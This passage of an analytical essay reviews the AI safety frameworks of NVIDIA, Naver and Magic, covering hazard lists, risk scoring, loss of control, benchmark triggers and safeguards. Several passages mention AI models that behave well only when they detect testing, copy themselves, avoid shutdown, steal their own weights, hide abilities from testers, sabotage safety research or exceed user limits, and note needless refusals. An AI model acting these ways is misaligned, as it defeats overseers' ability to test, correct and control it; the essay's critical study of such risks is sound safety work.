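- At-scale discrimination, meaning bias and unlawful discrimination by AI systems.

NVIDIA says it identified these hazards through its own risk analysis and confirmed them against existing literature. The works it cites include a British government report on the future risks of frontier AI and OpenAI's account of its approach to frontier risk. But NVIDIA publishes no scores for the four hazards or for any it rejected, so outsiders can't tell why it chose these four. The formula could at most have ranked hazards that somebody had already thought of.

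NVIDIA's list leaves out loss of control and automated AI research, and Stelling and colleagues found no explanation for either omission. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in the passages METR quotes, specifies four systemic risks: CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. NVIDIA's list is the same except that it has discrimination instead of loss of control.

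This is odd for a company that scores every model on its autonomy. NVIDIA probably scores autonomy because autonomy makes ordinary errors worse, which is a different worry from loss of control. An agent that acts without approval does go to the committee at MR5, but none of the four hazards would lead the committee to ask whether the agent might copy itself or avoid being shut down.

Some of NVIDIA's suggested safeguards would help with loss of control anyway. For example, it suggests limiting long tasks and tool use, and stopping models from setting themselves new sub-goals, to make hazards more predictable. It also suggests keeping a human involved in high-stakes decisions to slow the onset of hazards.

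The tests don't have this accidental benefit. Simkin and colleagues list benchmarks for false statements, biased language and hazardous knowledge, and others that NVIDIA could adapt to detect malicious code or toxic compounds. NVIDIA also runs its Garak scanner before release to check for known weaknesses such as jailbreaks. A model could pass all of these tests and still behave differently when it detected no sign of monitoring.

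### The case for judging a model by its use

Simkin and colleagues admit that a simple method of sorting models has "known challenges around reliability", but they consider their three criteria a better proxy for risk than compute thresholds. Under a compute threshold, a model gets extra scrutiny if its training took more than a set amount of computation.

They support this with examples more than evidence, but the examples are good. An object detector that monitors stock levels in a shop can do little damage, while the same kind of detector tracking surgical instruments in an operating theatre could contribute to injuring a patient, even though both might have taken the same amount of computation to train. Judging risk by compute can also miss a small specialised model, such as one for molecules, that is more useful to a poisoner than a much larger chatbot.

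IBM researchers Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) make a fuller version of this argument in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*. They argue that a model's use should determine which risks matter. An invented fact is a serious problem in a summary of a legal contract but a minor one in a summary of a film review. They point out that developers used to train a separate model for each problem, such as deciding whether to approve a loan, so governing the model meant governing its use. A general-purpose model has many uses, and someone has to assess each one.

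Assessing a model by its use is difficult because the developer usually isn't involved when that use begins. Piorkowski and colleagues propose splitting the work so that the people who know each part of a system best assess its risks, with some risks belonging to the model wherever it is deployed. NVIDIA does a little of this by recording its assumptions and the model's known limitations in model cards for customers. But customers can't easily assess whether a model can explain how to make nerve agents, and those most eager to find out may intend to misuse it.

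An advantage of compute thresholds is that developers can't lower the amount of computation by describing the model differently. Under NVIDIA's scoring, a chatbot can be rated MR2 or MR5 depending on one phrase in its description. It may also matter that NVIDIA sells the chips developers use for this computation, which gives it a commercial reason to prefer another test.

The bigger problem with judging a model by its use is misuse. Knowing the intended use helps a reviewer work out what happens if a product fails at its job, but people who misuse a model use it for something else. No company will list biological weapons as an intended use. For CBRN and cyber offence, two of the hazards on NVIDIA's own list, a reviewer can learn almost nothing from the intended use and has to decide based on what the model can do.

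NVIDIA scores a model's capabilities by the type of task it performs, not by how well it performs it. The "text generation" category includes both a simple model that writes limericks and a model that could guide a beginner through growing a pathogen. G42's thresholds are vague, but they would separate those two models.

### What happens when someone downloads the model

NVIDIA describes itself as a provider of open-source models and distributes many of its models as files for customers to run themselves. Scoring by use does not work for models distributed this way.

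Suppose NVIDIA releases a tutoring model. It scores 2 for its use in education and 2 for its ability to generate text. NVIDIA's published table has no autonomy score for a downloadable file, but a model that only answers questions would presumably score 1, so the model is rated MR2. Someone then downloads it, adapts it for military planning and connects it to software that lets it act without approval. Under the same table, its use now scores 4 and its autonomy 5. The model now needs the heaviest review instead of the lightest, but NVIDIA doesn't know that it needs to be reassessed.

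Only the capability score still describes the model after the download, and further training by the new owner can make that score out of date too. NVIDIA's rule about lowering scores has the same problem. A topic filter may justify moving a model from MR5 to MR4 while it is on NVIDIA's servers, but someone with the weights can run the model without the filter.

The safeguards in the disinformation example are also weaker for an open-weight model. NVIDIA can't limit how much people generate on their own computers. Users can switch off a separate prompt filter, and if the software that generates the text adds the watermark, they can leave that out too. The remaining risk is then back at 48, although the model card might still list it as 5.

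Simkin and colleagues concede that a downloadable model offers "fewer opportunities to mitigate potential risks", but add that it isn't always riskier than a complete system. A downloadable translation model, for example, is safer than a badly made self-driving car. They also say that engineers should consider the method of release when they analyse hazards. But the method of release isn't one of the three criteria for the MR score, so open release doesn't by itself lead to a stricter review.

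NVIDIA has stricter rules for a model that shows frontier capabilities before deployment. It would initially give only essential personnel access to the weights and limit retraining in its own NeMo Customizer tool. These precautions are sensible while NVIDIA controls the model, but Simkin and colleagues give no test for when the restriction on access may end. Both measures are useless after an open release, as is most of the paper's advice for emergencies, such as going back to an earlier version or removing the model from the market. NVIDIA's licences prohibit certain uses, but they are unlikely to deter someone planning a chemical attack.

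One remedy would be to score an open-weight model by the worst use and highest autonomy that a downloader could reasonably give it. That would probably make every capable language model MR5 and create a lot of work for the committee. NVIDIA could reduce that work by doing this only for models that do well on tests for the four hazards, but it would then need capability thresholds, which it has so far done without.

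### Whether NVIDIA has any frontier models

Simkin and colleagues say that NVIDIA has no frontier models under development, but their definition excludes a model that only equals the best. A company could therefore stay in second place for years with extremely capable models and never have a frontier model.

NVIDIA was already using the word "frontier" in a similar way in 2023, when its chief scientist, Bill Dally, spoke at a US Senate hearing. According to NVIDIA's account, he described frontier models as going beyond ChatGPT and other existing models, and as being built at a "gigantic scale". The standard for a frontier model has risen a great deal since then, so a model that would have been well past the frontier in 2023 could be an ordinary product by 2025 and still be just as able to help someone write malware.

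The definition matters because Simkin and colleagues list the four hazards specifically for frontier models. They also say that NVIDIA can use its existing framework to find emerging capabilities in its other advanced models, and any model with a wide variety of undefined capabilities should be MR5 whether or not it leads the world. But elsewhere they write "MR5 (frontier models)", as if MR5 models and frontier models were the same. If so, NVIDIA had no model in development that needed checking for the four hazards, though otherwise its general-purpose models may well have needed it.

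NVIDIA probably published the first version of its framework in February or March 2025, perhaps slightly after the deadline. An early copy of *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's running list of what companies have published, includes xAI's draft from February 2025 but lists NVIDIA among the signatories without a framework. By March, METR (2025) counted NVIDIA's framework as the twelfth.

The current text is marked "Applicable from August 2025". That could mean NVIDIA revised the framework that summer, or that it had set a later starting date for the original text. A later, undated copy of METR's list marks four other companies' frameworks as updated, but not NVIDIA's, and it shows no newer version. NVIDIA's statement that it was not developing frontier models comes from the text marked August 2025 and may no longer be true.

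## Naver: from loss of control and misuse to risks in services

Naver has written two frameworks that cover quite different risks. The first, from June 2024, covers people losing control of AI and people misusing it. The second, from July 2026, covers the harm that AI features in Naver's search engine, shops and other services could do to users and everyone else. Its categories don't include loss of control, and Naver doesn't explain why in the framework.

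### Two risks, each with its own instrument

The 2024 framework was the first of its kind in South Korea, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI*. In the framework, NAVER defines loss of control as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". In the Korean version, NAVER (2024) explains this as a grave risk that humans will be unable to influence AI systems in the future. A model that copied itself to a few rented servers would have escaped its developer's control, but it would not meet this definition because it would not have severely disempowered the human species.

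The English version defines misuse as using AI to develop "hazardous biochemical weapons" or otherwise using it against its original purpose. The second part is so broad that it would include a student using an AI shopping assistant to write an essay.

Naver handles misuse and loss of control separately because it thinks they arise differently. According to the Korean version, misuse can happen however simple or advanced a system is, so Naver looks at what the system is for and what safeguards it needs. Some people expect loss of control to become possible once AI is advanced enough, so Naver checks for it as its systems improve.

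This distinction holds for misuse such as spam, which people can write with a simple model. It doesn't hold for the worst kinds of misuse, which depend on capability just as loss of control does. A simple model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, which is why G42 has a capability threshold for biological weapons, though Naver has no equivalent.

The two language versions also differ on how loss of control relates to progress in AI. In the English version, Naver plans to examine whether the risk is "positively correlated" with the advancement of AI systems. In the Korean version, it says that the risk does not rise steadily with performance, although it might appear at an advanced stage. If the Korean version is right, the risk could appear suddenly, so a series of reassuring reviews would be weak evidence about the next model.

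Naver soon described both risks differently. In an August 2024 post, NAVER (2024) gives disinformation and scams as examples of misuse and warns that people may hand too much power to AI or leave decisions to it altogether. People would agree to each step of this gradual loss of control, and testing a single model would probably not reveal it. The post adds a third type of risk, technological limitations, such as false answers and biased training data. The framework mentions these limitations but has no instrument for them.

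### A schedule for loss of control, but no test

Naver's instrument for loss of control is the AI Risk Assessment Scale, which sorts AI into three levels:

- Hyperscale AI, meaning very large systems, has no evaluation cycle.
- Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems that exist now or will exist in the next few years, gets an assessment every three months. It gets an extra one if its performance increases sixfold before the three months are up.
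- Future AI has no schedule yet. Naver will decide on one when it knows what such systems can do.

It is unclear which level applied to Naver's own HyperCLOVA X. In one sentence of the August 2024 post, Naver calls it both "a frontier AI model" and the world's third hyperscale generative model. It would need at least four assessments a year if it counted as a frontier model, but none if it was only hyperscale.

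Capability has no natural unit, so it is hard to say when a model has become six times better. Naver therefore suggests using the approximate computing power used in training as the measure. If a model took six times as much as its predecessor, an extra assessment would be due immediately.

Training computation is easy to measure, but it misses improvements that need little or no extra training, such as new tools. A chatbot that gains the ability to spend a customer's money becomes more dangerous, even though its training computation hasn't changed. Naver also doesn't specify the starting point for the comparison. If it compares each model only with the one before, two threefold increases in a row wouldn't trigger an assessment, even though together they make a ninefold increase.

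The schedule isn't tied to releases either. Suppose Naver assesses its models on 1 January and releases a new one on 10 February that took five times as much computation as the last. The scale doesn't require another assessment until 1 April, seven weeks after the public release. A separate procedure would still require Naver to check the model for misuse before releasing it.

The biggest gap is in the assessment itself. Naver's framework schedules quarterly reviews but gives very little guidance on how to carry them out. It names no tests for loss of control, such as whether a model can copy itself, misleads its testers, or tries to avoid being shut down. It also specifies no result that would stop a release or lead to stronger safeguards. G42 at least commits to acting when a model crosses a threshold.

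Naver did set out who would handle a worrying result. The Future AI Center, a safety research organisation, would discuss it first. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon* reports that Naver created the center in January 2024 and placed it directly under the chief executive. A risk management working group would then decide whether to tell the board, and the board's risk management committee would make the final decision. The committee could presumably have stopped a release, and any sensible committee would have done so if a model had tried to escape, but the scale did not require it to.

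### The four cells of the misuse matrix

The AI Risk Assessment Matrix, which covers misuse, is more useful because each result leads to an action. Naver classifies a system by whether its purpose is general or special and whether its need for safeguards is low or high. The rules below are Naver's, and the examples are hypothetical, although Naver has used biochemical development to illustrate the third row.

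| Purpose | Need for safeguards | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Low | Deploy, then monitor | A tool that shortens news articles |
| General | High | Withhold until more safeguards have reduced the risk | A chatbot that explains how to make a toxin if someone words the request cleverly |
| Special | Low | Offer only to authorised users | A model that helps qualified chemists develop biochemical substances |
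| Special | High | Do not deploy | A model that designs new toxins and is too dangerous even for qualified users |

Under the second row, the chatbot isn't released while it still needs safeguards, even if its purpose is harmless. This avoids the main weakness of NVIDIA's use-based scoring.

The third row is confusing in English because Naver's example of a special use is "biochemical weaponization". Taken literally, this means Naver would let authorised users make weapons. The Korean text uses "development of biochemical substances" instead, which could include ordinary drug research. Naver's English announcement of the framework also uses the milder wording, so "weaponization" is almost certainly a translation error.

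There is a more serious inconsistency between the two documents on the last row. In the framework, Naver says it will not deploy a special-purpose system with a high need for safeguards, though it says such systems may exist "in theory". In the announcement, it says it withholds all systems with extensive safety needs, "regardless of their intended use", until further measures have reduced the risk enough. Under the framework, then, Naver could never release the toxin designer, but under the announcement it could do so once it had found good enough safeguards. The framework is the more formal document and presumably takes precedence.

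Naver doesn't define the line between a low and a high need for safeguards in either the English or the Korean version of its framework. In the English version, it asks teams from across the company to "calculate the probability of risks", which sounds like a numerical method, but in the Korean version it asks them only to assess whether a risk could arise.

Naver also promises to keep general-purpose systems from displaying special-use abilities. For example, the toxin chatbot would have to refuse to give its recipe. The model might still be capable of producing the recipe, so the safeguard would work only as long as nobody found a way around the refusal. Unlike G42, Naver sets no standard for how hard it should be to get around.

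### Who and what the 2026 framework protects

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (ASF 2.0) is dated 7 July 2026, and the company presented it at a forum in Seoul the next day. The framework classifies risks by who might suffer and what they might lose. Naver names three groups to protect: users, members of society, and the "AI service ecosystem". Naver combines these with three values: life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination.

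That makes nine categories of risk. Naver gives no examples for them, but these would probably fit:

| | Users | Members of society | AI service ecosystem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and physical safety | An assistant recommends a dangerous dose of medicine | A chatbot helps someone to poison strangers | Unclear |
| Economic value | A shopping agent orders the wrong laptop | A scammer uses a writing tool to produce fake invoices | AI summaries take readers away from the websites they draw on |
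| No unjust discrimination | A job search hides vacancies from older users | An image generator shows one ethnic group as criminals | A shopping agent favours some sellers for no good reason |

Naver doesn't define the ecosystem, which presumably consists of the sellers, publishers and other businesses that depend on its services. It isn't obvious how an ecosystem can have physical safety. Naver mentions only users and the public when it explains physical safety, so the ninth category may be there just to complete the grid.

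By September, Naver had divided the risks much more finely. 정 reports in *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개* that the company has a list of 110 risks, called N-ARTI, which lets it apply the same standards across services. Naver has also built a toolkit, N-ASET, that rates an AI's answers for both harmfulness and usefulness. This should discourage needless refusals. Refusing to say how much of a painkiller is safe to take, for example, does no direct harm but isn't much help.

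Help with biological weapons would belong under the safety of members of society. Naver says the new categories build on the misuse risks in the 2024 framework, but it no longer mentions biochemical weapons and doesn't mention cyberattacks. A reviewer could put either threat into the grid, but ASF 2.0 doesn't specifically require anyone to test for them.

### The new impact matrix

After identifying a service's risks, Naver uses the AI Impact Assessment Matrix to decide how much care to take. A service is in the "special domain" if it works in an area where South Korean law recognises AI as high-impact, and in the "general domain" otherwise.

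| Service | Naver's rating | What Naver does |
|---|---|---|
| Special domain, high impact | High risk | Assesses the impact before launch and keeps evaluating safety afterwards |
| Special domain, low impact | Notable risk | Sets up suitable safety measures in advance |
| General domain, broad scope | Notable risk | Sets up suitable safety measures in advance |
| General domain, narrow scope | Low risk | Sets up safety measures, then deals with problems after launch |

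Naver's rule that a wider scope can call for stronger measures is sensible, because the scope of a service can change quickly. 박 reports in *네이버, AI탭 안전성까지 챙긴다…‘ASF 2.0’ 공개* that AI Tab, a conversational search service that can take users through to shopping and bookings, passed four million users about two months after its test version came out in April 2026. At that scale, an occasional mistake that would cause a handful of complaints in a small trial could affect thousands of people.

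The matrix mixes up scope and impact. In the accompanying text, Naver reserves the notable rating in the general domain for services with a high expected impact, and the low rating for those with a narrow scope and a low impact. A popular weather summary that rarely does anyone serious harm fits neither description. A specialised tool with few users could be rated too low because its scope is narrow, even if one of those users could do enormous damage with it.

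Naver has also changed what it means by "special". In 2024, its example of a special use was biochemical development. In 2026, special domains are those set by law, and Naver doesn't say whether biochemical development is one of them.

The largest change is that no cell of the new matrix rules out deploying a service. In the 2024 matrix, two of the four cells did, one until the risk had fallen and the other outright. The strictest requirement is now an impact assessment before launch, followed by continued evaluation. Naver says it will determine whether a service meets its safety standards, and a service that failed would presumably have to wait. But Naver doesn't specify the standards or commit to cancelling a service that can't meet them.

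Service teams carry out ASF 2.0 with guidance from the AI Safety Center, which Naver set up in March 2026, and the board makes the final decisions. Much of the daily work goes through CHEC 2.0, a consultation process that covers each service from planning through the period after launch. Naver describes the centre as independent, but its stated job is to guide, support and train the service teams, and Naver does not say that its safety staff can block a launch.

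### Services, combined models and the AI Basic Act

Naver adopted the new approach partly because, it says, it is building AI into its existing services, including search and shopping, and the same model can pose different risks in different services. If a model invents a detail in a weather summary, someone may get caught in the rain, but the same error by a shopping agent may lead someone to pay for the wrong product.

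Naver's second reason is that a service may now combine several models, some from other companies, whereas in 2024 one large language model typically handled every request. Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, quotes Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy, as saying that the challenge now extends beyond "simply making a single model safe" to running services that combine models and serve tens of millions of people. For example, one model might correctly label a product review as untrustworthy, but a second model that summarises the reviews might never receive the label. The shopper would then get bad advice even though each model could pass its own tests.

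The third reason is South Korea's AI Basic Act, which came into force on 22 January 2026. Its clearest effect on Naver's framework is on the impact matrix, where Naver uses the Act's definition of "High-Impact AI" to decide which services are in the special domain. If lawmakers add a new area to the definition, Naver's strictest reviews should extend to it without a change to the framework. But services in a dangerous area that lawmakers leave out start in the general domain. Naver also promises clear notices where people might mistake AI-generated material for the real thing, although it doesn't attribute this promise to the Act.

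### What happened to loss of control

None of these reasons explains why Naver dropped loss of control from its framework, since a company can review its shopping agent and also check whether its most capable model might escape human control. In ASF 2.0, Naver says it has refined the misuse risks from 2024, but it says nothing about loss of control, the other half of the old framework.

Among the press reports of the launch, Lee, 박 and 아시아투데이's *네이버, AI 안전성 체계 ‘ASF 2.0’ 공개…서비스 중심 관리* all repeat the three reasons and describe a move from judging a model's performance to judging a service's context, uses and impact, but none mentions that a category of risk has gone. The news reports present the new framework purely as an expansion, and 정 describes it as covering the performance and risk level of models as well as the protection of users. But ASF 2.0 contains no schedule for reviewing a model's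 capabilities and nothing that corresponds to the old scale.

The 2024 texts contain some clues. Naver's announcement of the first framework listed human disempowerment ahead of misuse, so the company was open about the idea. But the Korean version presents loss of control as a worry that society has and that Naver should take into account, and defines it as a future risk. Naver may have concluded that such a risk has no place in a framework for services people use today. This is a guess, though, and Naver could just as well have decided that the scale had too little detail to keep.

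The old scale may still be in effect. Naver still had the 2024 document on its website in August 2026, and the cover names the AI Safety Center as its manager. The centre didn't exist until March 2026, so Naver must have reissued the document after that date. The reissue has the same scale and misuse matrix as the web version that NAVER (2024) posted in August 2024, and its governance section still refers to the Future AI Center.

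ASF 2.0 has probably replaced the 2024 framework. Naver now calls the 2024 version a "Beta", and Lee describes ASF 2.0 as an update of it. But the old document carries no notice of withdrawal, and ASF 2.0 doesn't revoke the quarterly reviews. If Naver still carries out those reviews, it could easily confirm this.

### The case for managing services

The best argument for the change is that Naver mostly runs services. Its users are much more likely to lose money through a shopping agent's mistake than to be disempowered by HyperCLOVA X. A framework that covered only disempowerment and misuse would be little help to the team building that agent, whereas ASF 2.0 gives the team a list of people to consider and a process to follow. Naver says it applied CHEC 2.0 to AI Tab from design to launch.

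The old scale also worked poorly for services that use other companies' models. Naver may not know how much computation went into training those models, so it can't always tell when a sixfold increase has occurred, but it can still test the finished service.

Naver also gave up less than it seems, because the scale specified no tests and no result that would stop a release. A model could have gone through every quarterly review without anyone learning much about it. Keeping an empty procedure can even do harm if it reassures people that someone is dealing with the problem.

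Outside experts may have a larger role in Naver's new system. The company promises to seek independent experts' advice on safety evaluations and important decisions. *AI 안전성도 '셀프 점검'에서 외부 검증으로···네카오 대응은* (유, 2026) reports that Naver and Kakao, another large South Korean internet company, now combine their own assessments with outside checks. The change is welcome, although an expert who gives advice has less power than an auditor who can publish a critical report.

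### What a review of services can miss

Some risks come from the model itself and stay much the same wherever it is used. If a model behaves well only when it detects that someone is testing it, the weather team and the shopping team could both test it and find nothing wrong. Neither team would have much reason to look for the problem, and each might assume that the other had checked. The AI Safety Center is supposed to manage safety "from the model to the service", which could cover this, but ASF 2.0 describes no separate test for the model.

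A model can also be dangerous before it is part of any service, but ASF 2.0 has none of the thresholds for severe risk that Naver promised in Seoul. Naver called HyperCLOVA X a frontier model in 2024, so it would be awkward for the company to argue that the commitments don't apply because it has no frontier model.

The new categories can't easily accommodate disempowerment either. If people gradually handed so many decisions to AI systems that they could no longer take them back, none of the nine categories would clearly apply, because this could happen without anyone dying, losing money or suffering discrimination. Yet it is close to what Naver warned about in August 2024. A reviewer would have to wait until the systems caused a more familiar kind of harm.

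The timing is also unfortunate because Naver is introducing agents that, in its own description, "autonomously reason and act" within limits set by their users. An agent that exceeds those limits is a small, ordinary case of the loss of control that the 2024 framework described for humanity as a whole. If a shopping agent buys something its user told it not to buy, ASF 2.0 counts the lost money as a harm. Finding out why the agent ignored the instruction would be just as important, since the same fault could do far more harm in an agent with greater powers.

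Naver says that agents will change the types of risk it faces and that it will examine "risks that need to be newly defined". This leaves room for loss of control to return, preferably with a definition narrow enough to test. Naver could check whether its agents stop when told to, stay within their permissions and report honestly on what they have done. These checks would suit a service company, and a failed check could give Naver grounds to delay a launch, which the old scale never did.

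## Magic: a coding benchmark that triggers tests for dangerous capabilities

Naver scheduled its 2024 reviews by the calendar, but Magic times its tests by how well its models code. Under its AGI Readiness Policy, Magic must prepare dangerous-capability evaluations and plan its safeguards once its models score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public coding benchmark. Magic treats that score as a sign that its models are close enough to the frontier for the evaluations to be worth running, not as proof that they are dangerous.

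Magic had published the policy by August 2024, when METR mentioned it in a footnote to the first edition of its comparison. Magic was not one of the sixteen original Seoul signatories, so it seems to have written the policy on its own initiative and signed the Seoul commitments later.

### What happens above 50%

Magic checks the score at the end of a training run. If a model exceeds 50%, the company must, in the words METR quotes, "incorporate a full system of dangerous capabilities evaluations and planned mitigations" into the policy before substantial further development or a public release. If it lacks adequate evaluations when a model exceeds 50%, it will halt development until they are ready.

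If a new model scores 54%, for example, the engineering team, which runs the benchmark, must immediately tell the company's leaders and board. If Magic has not already prepared its evaluations, it stops improving its models while it develops those evaluations with help from experts. It then tests for several dangerous abilities. If the risk from any of them passes a "red-line", Magic adopts safeguards, and in the worst case it pauses development until it has contained the danger.

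The halt is the strongest part of the policy. Magic can't keep improving its models without evaluations, so it has a commercial reason to start on them early. Naver faced no consequence for never working out how to assess loss of control. The weak point is that Magic judges for itself whether its evaluations are "adequate".

Magic explicitly promises to run the evaluations before a release only for models that "exceed the current frontier of coding performance". In mid-2024 this condition was nearly the same as the trigger. *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, METR's template for companies behind the leaders, gives a LiveCodeBench score of 48.8% for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best coding models of the time.

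The two conditions no longer coincide, because the leading models have become much better at programming. If Magic trained a model today that scored 60%, it would need to have evaluations. But the model would be well behind the best ones, so the explicit promise to test it before release wouldn't apply. Magic would presumably run the evaluations it had just written anyway, and it could easily fix the problem by promising to run them on every model above the trigger.

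In its table, METR gives Magic no credit for conditions for halting deployment, which seems harsh. Magic says safeguards "will be required" for "wide use" if its evaluations show a danger, and METR described the policy in a 2024 footnote as a commitment not to deploy frontier coding models without evaluations and mitigations. The phrase "wide use" would allow a limited release, but so would G42's promise to "restrict" deployment, and METR gave G42 credit for that.

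### What 50% on LiveCodeBench means

LiveCodeBench gives models programming problems, mostly from coding contests, and checks whether their solutions work. Its paper, *LiveCodeBench* (2024), describes it as an extensible framework that keeps adding new problems. This limits contamination, where a model has seen the test problems in training and can repeat the answers from memory.

The drawback of a changing test is that it doesn't provide a fixed mark. Claude's 48.8% was for problems from two months of 2024, with one attempt at each. A similar model might get 45% on a harder batch from the following year. It might also solve 46 out of 100 problems with one attempt at each, and 58 with five. Magic's trigger is simply "50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench", so the choice of problems and the number of attempts could decide whether development has to stop.

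The engineers who make that choice work for the company that would have to stop. Magic says only that external advisers may "potentially" help them. The engineers could keep a model at 49% without cheating, simply by putting little effort into the prompts. Stelling and colleagues score Magic 0% on justifying that its testing would match the efforts of someone trying to misuse the model. A member of staff does have to report the scores to the board every quarter, so the directors would at least notice a model that stayed just below the threshold.

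Magic also uses private coding benchmarks. These could show that a model had only memorised public problems, or that it did badly on contest puzzles but well on real software. But outsiders can't check the scores.

METR observes that Magic and xAI rely on numerical benchmarks more heavily than most of the twelve companies. xAI uses its scores to decide whether a model is safe to release. For example, the model has to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Magic uses its benchmark only to decide when to start detailed evaluations for dangerous capabilities. If the score is a few points off, the company starts its safety work a little too early or too late, but the evaluations can still find the danger.

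### The four threat models

Magic makes coding tools, but its policy covers more than hacking and automated AI research. It lists four threat models (routes by which a model could contribute to a catastrophe), though it includes biological weapons only as a potential concern. Magic describes the capability levels below as "illustrative", so they are closer to a first draft than to finished thresholds.

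| Threat model | Level that would require strong safeguards |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | The model is effective in real operations. For example, it makes finding unknown software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert, or it gets at a major government's classified information. |
| Automated AI research | The model dramatically speeds up the growth of effective computing power for AI, or can replace high-level machine learning researchers. |
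| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Given its own weights and told to do so, the model could keep itself running through cybercrime and use the proceeds to make any number of copies. |
| Biological weapons | With the model's help, a non-expert could make a viable pandemic agent, or an expert could make a novel biological threat. |

In another example for the cyber level, a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing power has "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. This is far more specific than G42's "powerful" operations because it describes the attacker and their resources, though it doesn't define how large a chance is "substantial".

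Nobody can test this directly, because it would mean letting a student attack a power station. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, explains that developers have to use substitutes. For example, they can test whether a model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen, since they can't let the amateur build a biological weapon. Magic would need substitutes like this for all four threat models.

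Magic's policy is the only one of the twelve that METR lists as treating autonomous replication as a separate threat model. OpenAI treats it as a subject for further research. According to METR, governments had already included it among the severe risks in the Ministerial Statement from the Seoul summit. However, Magic's level covers only a model that someone has given its own weights and told to replicate. It doesn't cover what a model does without instructions, such as trying to steal its own weights or hiding its abilities from testers.

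### Whether coding skill gives enough warning

Coding skill is relevant to cyber offence because attackers look for mistakes in software and write programs that exploit them. It is also relevant to AI research, much of which consists of writing and debugging the programs that train models. Microsoft considers a model to have a high level of "advanced autonomy" if it can complete the vast majority of coding tasks on its own at an expert's level.

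Coding skill is an imperfect guide to hacking skill, though. METR's template gives results on eyeballvul, a test of finding security flaws in code, where Claude 3 Opus scored 14.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a newer model and a better programmer, scored 13.1%. The one-point difference may well be noise, but the extra programming skill evidently hadn't made the newer model much better at finding flaws.

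Autonomous replication falls somewhere in between. A model would need to write software and manage servers, but under Magic's definition it would also have to make money from crime, perhaps by deceiving people, and contest problems don't test that.

A coding trigger is hardest to justify for biology, because knowing how to write efficient code doesn't help anyone grow a virus. Even so, the trigger might have worked for an ordinary general-purpose model in 2024. METR wrote that August that language models could give detailed advice relevant to making a biological weapon, but not substantially better help than a search engine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was then just under Magic's trigger. A model with a similar mix of abilities would therefore probably have crossed the 50% threshold, requiring Magic to prepare its biology tests, before it could give a terrorist much help.

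This trigger depends on coding and biology improving together, which they tend to do when a company trains on a broad mix of data. A model trained almost entirely on code might cross 50% while knowing hardly any biology, and Magic would waste some money on tests. A more dangerous case is a model trained on a lot of biology and little code, which could give expert advice on pathogens without ever reaching 50%.

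Magic is unlikely to build that second model while it specialises in coding, so the trigger is a tolerable early warning for Magic. It would be a bad choice for G42, which works in molecular biology, and would stop being a good one for Magic if it began training models for scientists.

### METR's cheaper tests for each hazard

METR's template keeps a general threshold and adds an easy-to-run test for each hazard. A developer counts as "pre-frontier" only if its models score below set thresholds on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and on every hazard test. The table shows METR's examples.

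| Hazard | Cheap test | Scores for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | ProtocolQA, with questions about laboratory procedures | Human expert 79%, o1-preview 73.1%, GPT-4o 57.4% |
| CBRN weapons | BioLP-Bench, on finding mistakes in such procedures | Average expert 38.4%, o1 33%, GPT-4o 20% |
| Cyber offence | eyeballvul | Claude 3 Opus 14.1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13.1% |
| Automated AI research | LiveCodeBench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

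METR uses LiveCodeBench only for automated AI research, which is closely connected to coding. For biology, it uses biology tests. These are also proxies, and METR concedes that simple benchmarks are only approximate, but near-expert performance on laboratory procedures is a much clearer warning of biological risk than skill at programming puzzles.

Under the template, a model specially trained on chemical or biological data also can't count as pre-frontier, whatever its scores. This condition would cover the specialized biology model that Magic's trigger misses, and checking it takes almost no effort because a developer knows what data it trained on.

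Crossing any mark triggers full evaluations, which the developer repeats at least every six months and whenever a model has used four times as much effective computing power as the last one it evaluated. Under the template, the developer also forecasts how much more training it would take to cross a mark. Magic checks its trigger at the end of a training run, so a long run could raise a model's score from 35% to 65% without any warning on the way.

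One advantage of Magic's policy over METR's template is that it gives a number. METR leaves the threshold scores blank for each company to fill in, suggesting only that they should be well below the scores of experts and leading models. A company could adopt the whole template and set thresholds so high that its models would never reach them. The best policy would combine Magic's halt with METR's hazard tests. These tests are mostly sets of questions with known answers, so adding them to a coding test would take little work.

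### Safeguards for a company that wants to automate AI research

Magic would introduce its main security measures "if and when we observe evidence" that its models are proficient at one of the four threats. The measures follow RAND's recommendations and include stronger protection for the model weights and strict limits on staff access. By then, however, the dangerous weights would already exist, and securing a company's computers can take a long time. In its template, METR asks developers to have the security ready before they build such a model.

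This order is surprising because Magic itself points out that its other safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring its output, generally work only while the company has secure possession of the model.

It is also hard to decide which requests a coding product should refuse. Magic gives a request for a cybersecurity exploit as an example of one to refuse, but a security engineer may need an exploit to show that a client's server is vulnerable. Magic would lose honest customers if its model refused all such requests, but accepting anyone's claim to be an engineer would help criminals.

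Automated AI research is a stranger risk for Magic to assess, because it is also the company's goal. According to *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic’s Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI*, an interview from Sequoia Capital, one of Magic's investors, Steinberger started the company in 2022 to automate the software engineering needed to reach artificial general intelligence. If Magic succeeds, its model will be able to replace high-level researchers, and Magic's policy calls for strong safeguards at that level of capability.

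Refusing harmful requests would do little here, because the most important user would probably be Magic itself, making an ordinary request to improve the next model. Magic says only that automated detection "may" apply to use inside the company. METR's template is much stricter. Before using such a model internally, a developer must publish a plan for keeping its safety techniques up to date with the model's abilities. It must also make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model won't do things like sabotage safety research.

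### Whether the trigger has gone off

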